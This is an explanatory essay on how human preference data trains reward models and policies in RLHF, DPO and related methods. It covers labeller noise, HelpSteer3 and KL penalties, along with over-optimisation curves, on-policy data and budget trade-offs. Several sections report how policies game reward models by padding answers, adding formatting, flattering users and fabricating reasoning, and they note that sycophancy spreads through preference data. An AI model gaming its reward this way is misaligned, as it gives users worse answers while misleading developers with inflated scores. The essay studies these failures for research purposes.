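Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of new labellers almost as well as those of the labellers they were trained on, so the models had mostly learnt preferences that the labellers shared. The researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained models on data from four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time.

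An accuracy of 70% sounds poor, but it's measured against labels that contain errors. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each labeller picks it with probability q. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726

The solution above one half is q = 0.836, so each labeller is right about 84% of the time, and even a perfect judge would agree with one only 84% of the time. We can estimate the reward model's accuracy, a, in the same way. If it picks the better answer with probability a, it agrees with a new labeller with probability 0.836a + 0.164(1 − a). Setting this to 0.696 gives a = 0.79, not far below the labellers' 0.84.

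One can also work out how much information a label carries. An error-free comparison between two answers that are equally likely to be better carries one bit. Errors reduce this to:

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) = 0.36 bit

It therefore takes nearly three of these comparisons to carry as much information as one perfect comparison. Collecting several labels for the same pair helps, because the majority vote of three labellers is right about 93% of the time.

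All of this assumes that one answer is better, that each answer is equally likely to be better, that every labeller has the same error rate on every pair, and that labellers' errors are independent. None of these assumptions is quite true, and their failures have different effects.

Labellers may also disagree because some pairs are harder to judge than others. If they always agreed on 45% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, they would still agree about 72.6% of the time overall. The average comparison would then carry 0.45 bits of information, all of it from the clear pairs, and extra votes on the others would add nothing. Real data probably lies between this case and the previous one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better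 and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some disagreement between labellers arises because individual labellers are inconsistent.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also treats noise as dependent on the prompt, with complex or ambiguous prompts causing more disagreement. It estimates that 39% of labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic's early work in 2022. If labellers made independent errors at that rate on every pair, two of them would agree only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The estimate makes more sense as a sign that many pairs have no clear winner.

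Shared errors are a more serious problem, because they raise agreement without improving accuracy. If every labeller prefers confident answers, they may all choose a confident mistake, and collecting more votes won't correct it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found evidence that people's inconsistency skews ratings in a particular direction. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled out, but when they removed the least consistent annotators from the data they studied, average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

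Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels record no preference, because the task forces people to answer questions on which they have no view. Other labels reflect different readings of the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The first kind of label should be dropped or given less weight, and the second calls for clearer instructions. Their evidence comes from value-laden judgements, and they accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so it would be wrong to apply their figures to every comparison of two summaries.

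### What careful collection achieves: HelpSteer3

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are an example of well-funded human data collection. The company released the first in 2023 and HelpSteer2-Preference, with 9,125 comparisons, in 2024. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the main recent dataset, which contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. According to Lambert, the HelpSteer line includes the largest recent human preference datasets that a developer has released for its models.

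The prompts came from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, and 17 different models wrote the answers. Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers, on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and gave a short reason. They could look facts up online but not use AI tools. Judges needed a relevant degree for the science subset, software engineering experience for the code subset, and fluency for the multilingual subset.

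| Subset | Comparisons | Agreement (weighted kappa) | How much longer preferred answers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 8.7% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 | 10.6% |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 3.6% |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1 and larger penalties for larger disagreements. The overall value was 0.89, which is very high, partly because of filtering. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The figure therefore describes the cleaned dataset and is not comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%. Filtering removes both careless labels and pairs on which thoughtful people disagree.

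The graded scale lets training use the strength of a preference, which the basic loss ignores. Wang and colleagues used a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a pair rated "much better" counts three times as much as one rated "slightly better". In the team's earlier work, the scaled loss did better than both the basic loss and the loss Meta used for Llama 2, which requires a wider gap between the two scores when the preference is stronger.

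They tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks made of pairs with a known correct answer. The model trained only on the multilingual subset did best on RM-Bench, with 82.4%, and the one trained on the three English subsets did best on JudgeBench, with 73.7%. The best reward models reported when those benchmarks came out scored 70.1% and 64.3%. Training one model on all 40,000 or so comparisons pulled its single score in different directions, and it did worse than the best specialised model on each benchmark, with 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench.

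A reward model trained on the code subset alone did poorly on the benchmarks' coding questions, scoring 54.8% on JudgeBench's. The benchmarks count only whether a program is correct, but the model had learnt from annotators who were also told to consider whether it had useful comments and followed good style.

Other recent collections are smaller or more specialised. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses in its experiments, has 10,461 pairs and records how strong each preference was and how long the annotator took. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons in which people asked two hidden models to build a website and voted for the one they preferred. Users were included only if they spent at least a minute trying out the results. This is a sensible way to deal with skimming, since a website can look fine without working, but it makes every label slower to collect.

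### Length, formatting and flattery

Lambert names several biases that pass easily from preference data into models. The opening of an answer can influence the verdict too much. Labellers may reward flattery, or agreement with the user's stated beliefs, even when it makes an answer less truthful. They may also favour long answers and certain formatting.

Flattery is hard to remove because it reflects people's own tendencies, and a developer may not think to mention it in the instructions. Detecting it also requires knowing what the user believed and whether that belief was true. Lambert reports a question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Using a different person might reduce the reward for flattery, but it makes live conversations impractical because each new turn depends on the previously chosen answer.

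Length is easier to measure, but a preference for longer answers isn't always a bias, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. HelpSteer3's guidelines told annotators to lean towards the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied, but the preferred answers were still longer in every subset. They also used more headings and bold text.

RM-Bench can separate length from quality because it has short and long versions of both correct and incorrect answers. When both answers were short, the reward model trained on the English subsets preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was long, and adding headings, lists and bold text to the incorrect answer lowered it to 54.9%. The multilingual model, whose training data had the smallest gap in length, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3% and then to 76.7%. The two subsets also differed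 in their prompts, languages and annotators, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but the pattern is what one would expect if the reward models had learnt the bias from their data.

Wang and colleagues then trained a policy with each of these reward models, starting from Llama 3.3 70B. The average answer on one set of test questions stayed at about 1,830 characters with the multilingual reward model but grew to 6,920 with the English one. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music as text, the policy trained with the English reward model added an introduction to the notation, an explanation of the tune, a list of software and tips for composers. Its score on the same test rose from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10, but an AI judge gave the scores, and such judges also respond to length.

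Wang and colleagues partly defend the long answers, since beginners may find the extra material useful and readers can skip what they don't need. Many of the general annotators may have been beginners on niche topics, in which case their labels accurately recorded what they needed, though an expert who wanted only the tune would not need the rest. But the annotators favored longer answers only modestly. In the English subsets, preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning amplified this preference until the model's answers were nearly four times as long as before.

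## Reinforcement learning and why preference data goes out of date

Reinforcement learning turned the annotators' mild taste for longer answers into a nearly fourfold increase by repeating one step many thousands of times. The policy answers a prompt, such as the request for ideas about a flagging career, and PPO makes the answer more likely if its score is high after the KL penalty. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. Training tries to maximise the average of the following total over many prompts and answers:

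r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to the whole answer, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability the SFT model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive if the answer is more likely under the policy than under the SFT model, and negative if it is less likely. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence is never negative, and it gives the penalty its name.

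The penalty can reverse which of two answers earns more. Suppose that β is 0.05 and that the policy writes both a plain list of five ideas and a padded one with headings and encouragement:

| | Plain list | Padded list |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Log probability under the policy | −60 | −90 |
| Log probability under the SFT model | −62 | −120 |
| Difference | 2 | 30 |
| Penalty (0.05 × difference) | 0.1 | 1.5 |
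| Total | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The padded list has the higher score but the lower total. A difference of 30 means that the policy makes this answer about ten trillion times as likely as the SFT model does. Over 100 tokens, that requires making each token only about 35% more likely. If β were 0.01, the padded list would have the higher total, 1.70 to 1.18.

Developers have chosen very different strengths for the penalty. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 0.05 for most of their runs in *RewardBench 2*. *Llama 2* reports 0.01 for Meta's smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used 0.001 for the early Anthropic assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and suspected that they could have left the penalty out. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because reward models score on different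 scales.

To update the policy, PPO compares each total with an estimate of the policy's expected total. The estimate comes from another network, which Ouyang and colleagues started from a copy of the reward model. PPO makes answers with totals above the estimate more likely and the others less likely. Meta ran 200 to 400 of these updates with 512 answers in each, so its reward models scored roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers per run. At about 330 seconds per update, a run with the 70-billion-parameter model took between 18 and 37 hours.

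In this procedure, the SFT model is the policy's starting point and the reference for the penalty, and it also generated most of the answers that InstructGPT's labellers compared. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) still describes the usual reference as the policy's first version, typically a model after supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic made its equivalent of the SFT model without human demonstrations. Bai and colleagues put sample conversations in front of a base model's input, then trained models to make the same predictions without those conversations.

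At the start of training, the policy produces the kind of answers the reward model was trained to score. Each update then moves the policy's output a little further from those answers.

### Where the reward model stops being reliable

The reward model is trained only on the answers in the comparisons, so it extrapolates when it scores other answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length as an example. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher, even when they are far longer than any the labellers saw and the extra length no longer helps.

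Bai and colleagues found that their reward models failed on some unfamiliar text. For a question about how US presidential elections work, researchers wrote one answer that admitted not knowing and another that confidently said there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs 250. (The real numbers are 538 and 270.) The reward models scored the confident answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training comparisons contained only answers written by models. The reward models may also have learned to favour answers that merely looked well researched, because the crowdworkers who made the comparisons often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

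Random errors in the scores do little harm until something selects for them, as reinforcement learning does by making answers with inflated scores more likely. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the quality. Gao and colleagues show that quality then rises by only two thirds as much as the score. Quality still rises with the score, so this effect alone can't make the answers worse. For quality to fall, the errors must change as the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and Gao and colleagues expect that this explains most of the falls they measured.

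Bai and colleagues looked for such errors by training a separate reward model on each half of their comparisons. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two sets of scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test may miss some errors, because reward models trained on similar answers can make the same mistakes.

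According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model's errors matter most on the best answers. A reward model that misjudges these answers can seem adequate while the policy stays close to its starting point, but the policy's win rate collapses as its KL divergence from that point grows. Labellers have seen few answers this good, because the model that generated the comparison data rarely produced them.

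### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as judged by people levels off or falls. Measuring it with human judges would take a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the quality of the policies' answers. Researchers still use this design, although the models are outdated.

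In the reinforcement learning runs, one formula fitted the results well:

gain in quality = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
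| 4 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

The gain peaks at 1.79 when d = exp(a/b − 1), which is about 4.5 here. Lowering b to 0.3 would raise the peak gain to 3.09 and move it to d = 10.3. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower b and nearly the same a, so a policy could train against them for longer before its quality fell.

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy doesn't change and the reward model picks the best of n answers. With this method, the gain followed d × (a − bd). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

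More comparisons led to better answers and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

The KL penalty reduced how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't change its quality at any given distance, so the effect was much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep the policy from moving past the point where quality peaks, but raising that peak requires a better reward model.

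DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still relies on these two sets of results to explain over-optimisation, and it lists padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning as common forms.

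*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The policy stops short of what the data could support if K is well below log M, and it risks over-optimisation if K is well above log M.

They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by the judge and had them pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. With noise-free labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best quality reached, though for the smallest reward model plain log M fitted almost as well. Taken literally, the formula means that doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the limit by less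 than 3%.

However, Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, and their derivation assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. It therefore describes the value of enlarging a fixed dataset. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the answers the policy currently writes.

### Fresh comparisons at Anthropic and Meta

The usual remedy for an outdated reward model is to have people compare the current policy's answers, add their judgements to the old data, retrain the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. The curve suggests this could help a lot, because each round starts again on the steep part. In the made-up example, one stretch of distance 8 gains 1.35, while four stretches of distance 2, each with an updated reward model, would gain 4 × 1.45 = 5.8.

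Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but didn't test it. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Even if both assumptions hold, new rounds wouldn't recover the gains lost to random noise in the scores, because fresh answers don't reduce that noise.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected preference data in repeated rounds. Their first 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness used answers from their starting model. The next 52,000 used answers that an early reward model had picked, usually from 16 samples. The last 22,000 used answers from models trained with RLHF, which the team updated roughly every week for about five weeks. RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so crowdworkers often talked to several versions during the same period.

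Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings to separate the effect of newer data from that of more data. One used the 44,000 oldest comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three collections. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for collecting in rounds, but it doesn't show that the answers had to come from the policy itself, because the mixture also contained better and more varied answers, and the crowdworkers had probably become more skilled over the project.

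Even with weekly updates, the reward model's scores predicted larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the policy was trained to add one reply to conversations that other models had helped to write, while in live tests the earlier replies came from the policy and the version competing with it. The prompts in preference data can therefore go out of date along with the answers.

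Comparisons also became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model was right 74% of the time on the oldest collection, 70% on the second and 67% on the newest. So a and b probably would not stay constant from one round to the next.

Policies can learn poor responses when good answers are missing from the comparisons, as happened at an earlier stage of the project. For the data on harmful requests, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two answers, so the conversations rarely contained a thoughtful reply. The trained policies scored near the top of the range in this data, and many recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

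Meta worked on a larger scale, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons from its annotators in weekly batches. Lambert puts the number of collection stages at 14. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on the new kinds of answers that an improved policy produces, so Meta gathered comparisons on the latest versions before each new round of tuning. It also checked its policies with a more general reward model trained on public data and found no sign of over-optimisation, which the repeated rounds may have prevented.

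Relying only on the newest answers caused a different problem. In the early rounds, Meta fine-tuned each version on the highest-scoring answers from the previous one. The third version improved overall but got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding back the best answers from all earlier versions.

### Must the answers come from the policy?

On-policy data consists of answers from the model being trained, or from a close, recent version of it. Lambert describes the idea that such answers work best as an important assumption in collecting preference data, but also calls the need for them "not well documented". Lambert cites *RewardBench 2* in support of the assumption, although its experiments mainly tested something else.

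Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a policy against 17 different reward models. The policy started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Decent reward models all brought it to about the level of the DPO-trained version, which scored 60.3, even though the reward models differed widely in accuracy. The results were much worse when the reward model had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, although Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. The results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on a dataset with different prompts.

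These experiments show that the reward model's origin and its training prompts matter. They don't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, because the two preference datasets also differed in other ways.

The mismatch did much less damage when the policy did not change. When 113 reward models picked the best of 16 answers from the same Tülu model, their benchmark accuracy predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87. Picking the best of 16 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8 by Gao and colleagues' formula. A reward model can be good enough to choose among a policy's current answers and still work poorly for training the policy.

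Other results show that comparisons between one model's answers can help train another. Nearly all of Anthropic's early comparisons were between answers from models with 52 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning based on them also improved policies less than a fiftieth of that size, though training was less stable. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its reward model's training data and saw no harm from them. Using NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons, which included answers from many models, also raised a Llama policy's test score.

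The strongest contrary evidence comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also started from Tülu 3 8B SFT and trained it with DPO. Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model, wrote every preferred answer, and the even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so nobody judged the pairs. The trained model matched the finished Tülu 3 model across 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's developers had used much stronger models to write and judge answers.

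A simpler experiment shows how weak answers can teach a stronger model. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it in several ways on answers with fewer headings than that:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
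| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards three headings, while training on the comparison raised the number to 81, far more than in either answer. Because the model learns from the direction of the difference between two answers, a pair of weak answers can improve a strong model, but the same process can also take a trait much further than hardly anyone would want. On realistic data, Geng and colleagues found that the preferred answers couldn't be much worse than the policy's own if training was to help. Above that threshold, the size of the gap between the two answers mattered most.

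Later work suggests that answers from a single pair of models are often not enough. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training Qwen2 1.5B on data from a single pair raised its average score across seven benchmarks by only 0.55 points, averaged over five such datasets, each from a different pair. A mixed preference dataset designed for another model, OLMo 2 1B, raised the score by 3.18 points. Using varied data thus mattered more here than using data made for the policy.

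The developers of Olmo 3 used both kinds of data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes comparisons for its reasoning model in which the preferred answer shows clearly greater ability than the rejected one. Few open models showed their reasoning at the time, so the developers couldn't draw on a varied pool of models as in earlier recipes. For the version that answers without long reasoning, they added pairs ranked by an AI judge, which complemented the first kind.

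Borrowed answers may also pass on unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can spread through comparisons on neutral subjects. Its tests include delta-learning data.

The delta-learning results leave the question open for RLHF with a separate reward model. In these experiments, DPO trained the model on a fixed set of answers, so no reward model had to score new ones as the policy changed. The tests also mostly measured skills such as mathematics and coding rather than open-ended conversation.

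Overall, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the usual one: comparisons of other models' answers can produce large improvements, especially with DPO, but a long training run against a reward model needs comparisons that cover the answers the policy has come to write. The most obvious way to get those is to compare the policy's own answers.

### Replacing the base model

A new base model produces a different SFT model, even if developers train it on the same demonstrations. The policy then has a different starting point and reference, and it writes different answers from those in the old comparisons.

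The old reward model is the riskiest part to keep. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the training recipe behind a good reward model instead of the trained model. Meta started its reward models from versions of its chat model for a related reason. If the two models had learned different information, the reward model might give higher scores to answers with invented facts.

| Part of the pipeline | What to do with a new base model |
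|---|---|
| Prompts | Keep |
| Demonstrations | Keep, but check for facts the new model doesn't know |
| SFT model | Train again |
| Old comparisons | Keep as a starting set |
| Reward model | Train again, starting from the new model |
| New comparisons | Collect on the new model's answers before a long run |
| Reinforcement learning | Run again and readjust the penalty |

The old comparisons are still correct records of which answer people preferred, but their usefulness depends on how much better the new model is. If it writes better answers than both of those in most of the old pairs, a reward model trained on those pairs has to judge answers of a higher quality than those it was trained on. Meta faced a similar gap early in its project, when it had few comparisons of its own. It trained its first reward models on public datasets while its annotators produced new data.

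## Whether one dataset can do both jobs

A developer could spend a fixed budget on demonstrations, comparisons or both. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested these options in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They started from base models with fewer than ten billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples, and comparisons made up the rest. The researchers ran supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations first, then DPO on the comparisons.

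Each run targeted one of four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions or solving school mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers against reference answers, and automatic tests scored the other two tasks.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, the best mix had more comparisons than demonstrations, often about three to one. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). Since the larger set had more of both, the extra demonstrations apparently contributed almost nothing.

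Mixing the two kinds of data helped more on some tasks than on others. In mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone. Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked badly.

### DPO and the cold-start problem

When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only modestly at mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations largely solved it and raised results by 15% to 20% on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

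DPO's loss helps to explain what goes wrong. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in 2023 from the total that reinforcement learning maximises, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. If a policy could assign any probabilities at all, the best one would be:

π(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because that would mean scoring every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives:

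r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Call the remaining term the answer's implied score, s(y). Using implied scores in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

With β at 0.05, the plain and padded lists of career ideas from the earlier example have implied scores of 0.1 and 1.5. If the labeller preferred the plain list, the loss is 1.62, and training makes that list more likely relative to the padded one. If the labeller preferred the padded list, the loss is only 0.22, because that list already has the higher implied score.

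DPO thus needs no reward model. It also needs no separate set of prompts, because the policy doesn't generate answers during training. But it still needs the comparisons and a reference model, which usually comes from supervised fine-tuning.

The DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is dangerous with an example from earlier work. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of one half each and never gives C, and the only comparison prefers A to B. DPO can reach its lowest loss by reducing B's probability to zero, however the policy divides the rest between A and C. Reinforcement learning would not move any probability to C, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

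Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers to mathematics problems from each of several models. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step in a set format. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it included more reasoning in its answers but didn't follow the format reliably. When demonstrations made up a tenth of the same budget, the model learned the format and solved many more problems. If both answers in a pair include reasoning, training on that pair doesn't directly make one-word answers less likely.

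That can't be the whole explanation, because the problem also appeared with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which uses a good or bad label for each answer instead of pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that step-by-step solutions are too far from the base model's usual style, and that DPO penalises the move towards them. Lowering β weakens this penalty, but it improved mathematics results only slightly. Training on a few demonstrations first solves the problem more directly, because the model learns the style and then serves as DPO's reference model.

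### When one kind of data costs more

In these results, a demonstration and a comparison each count as one example even though their costs differ, so Raghavendra and colleagues also plotted the results for mathematics and instruction following against cost. Using GPT-4o had cost them about $0.0023 for each demonstration it wrote and $0.0011 for each comparison it judged, a ratio of roughly two to one. At $0.002 per demonstration and $0.001 per comparison, for example, $10 buys 5,000 demonstrations, or 1,000 demonstrations and 8,000 comparisons.

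They tried prices ranging from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a comparison to a comparison costing five times as much as a demonstration. At most of these prices, it was best to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the remaining money on comparisons. Buying mainly demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

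They took prices for human work from two earlier studies, using $0.50 to $1.00 for a written demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. They concluded that a demonstration costs between one and two times as much as a comparison, although these prices give a ratio of about 0.75 to 1.5. Both ranges fall well within the ratios they tested.

The researchers never used the same prompt in both datasets because sharing prompts had lowered performance in their early runs. They mention this in a single sentence without figures, which is enough reason to test shared prompts but not to rule them out. If the effect is real, a developer can't save money by collecting one set of prompts for both datasets.

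The results may also not apply to reinforcement learning with a reward model, because Raghavendra and colleagues used only DPO and KTO, which learn from a fixed set of answers. They trained each model for a single task, and 1,000 demonstrations may help less when they have to cover the many kinds of request a general assistant must learn.

### Using the preferred answer as a demonstration

A comparison contains a complete answer that somebody preferred, so a developer can train on that answer as a demonstration. Hong, Lee and Thorne did this in 2024 with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which combines the two kinds of training in one stage. Its loss adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer to a term that falls as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. ORPO therefore needs neither a separate set of demonstrations nor a reference model.

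With ORPO, a single dataset serves both purposes, but the preferred answers must be good enough to imitate. A pair of poor answers can still train a reward model, whereas ORPO would also teach the policy to imitate the better of the two.

A person or a capable model therefore still has to write good answers before anyone can compare them. A developer gets usable demonstrations at no extra cost if they already have comparisons between a strong model's answers, but not if they are starting from a base model.

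### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

The opposite approach is to start with demonstrations and let the model supply the rejected answers. Chen and colleagues' SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), from 2024, works in rounds:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the demonstration set.
2. Each written answer counts as preferred, and the model's own answer as rejected.
3. The model trains on these pairs with DPO's loss, using its version from the start of the round as the reference.

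As the model's answers come to resemble the written ones, the effects of the two answers in each pair on training increasingly cancel out. The goal of SPIN is therefore to match the demonstrations rather than surpass them, as Zeng and colleagues note.

It isn't obvious that SPIN learns anything that supervised fine-tuning would miss. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a simplified version makes exactly the same updates as supervised fine-tuning, on average. Their version replaces the log-sigmoid in the loss with the plain difference between the two scores. Training then raises the log probability of the written answer and lowers that of the model's own answer. The second part averages out to nothing:

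Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases a quantity fastest, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The model writes answer y with probability π(y), so lowering the log probability of its samples works, on average, to lower the total probability of all answers, which is always one whatever the parameters are.

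SPIN itself keeps the log-sigmoid, which gives some pairs more weight than others, so its results can differ from those of supervised fine-tuning. But the proof shows that the model's own answers don't by themselves add any information about quality.

Inverse reinforcement learning trains a separate reward model on such pairs. The reward model learns to score demonstrations above the policy's answers, the policy is trained to raise its own scores, and the two steps alternate. The procedure resembles RLHF, except that it always treats the demonstration as the preferred answer instead of having people compare the two.

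Zeng and colleagues argue that this generalises better than imitation. If a policy trained by imitation chooses one odd token, it may have to continue a text unlike any demonstration, and its errors can then accumulate. An older theoretical result bounds the damage, but the bound grows with the square of the answer's length. A reward model could still guide the policy in these unfamiliar situations. However, Zeng and colleagues also cite a newer analysis showing that imitation doesn't have this disadvantage on long outputs if training minimises the SFT loss exactly. Training a neural network can't guarantee that, so the theory leaves the question open.

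A more practical weakness is the assumption that the annotator's answer is always better than the model's. Once a policy writes as well as the annotators, as Meta's SFT model often did, the reward model will learn to give good answers lower scores because a model wrote them. Demonstrations alone can't reveal this mistake, because they contain no judgement of the model's answers.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and checkable answers

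A developer can train a model without either dataset when a program can check the answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, trained from a base model by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning or a learned reward model. The reward came from automatic checks of the model's answers to mathematics and programming problems.

DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Zeng and colleagues report that in one reproduction of DeepSeek's method, an answer earned 1 point for the right format and lost 1 for the wrong one. It earned another 2 for a correct result, and lost 1.5 for a wrong result or 2 if the program couldn't find a result.

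| Answer | Reward | Difference from the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Right format, correct result | 3.0 | 1.52 |
| Right format, wrong result | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| Right format, another wrong result | −0.5 | −0.12 |
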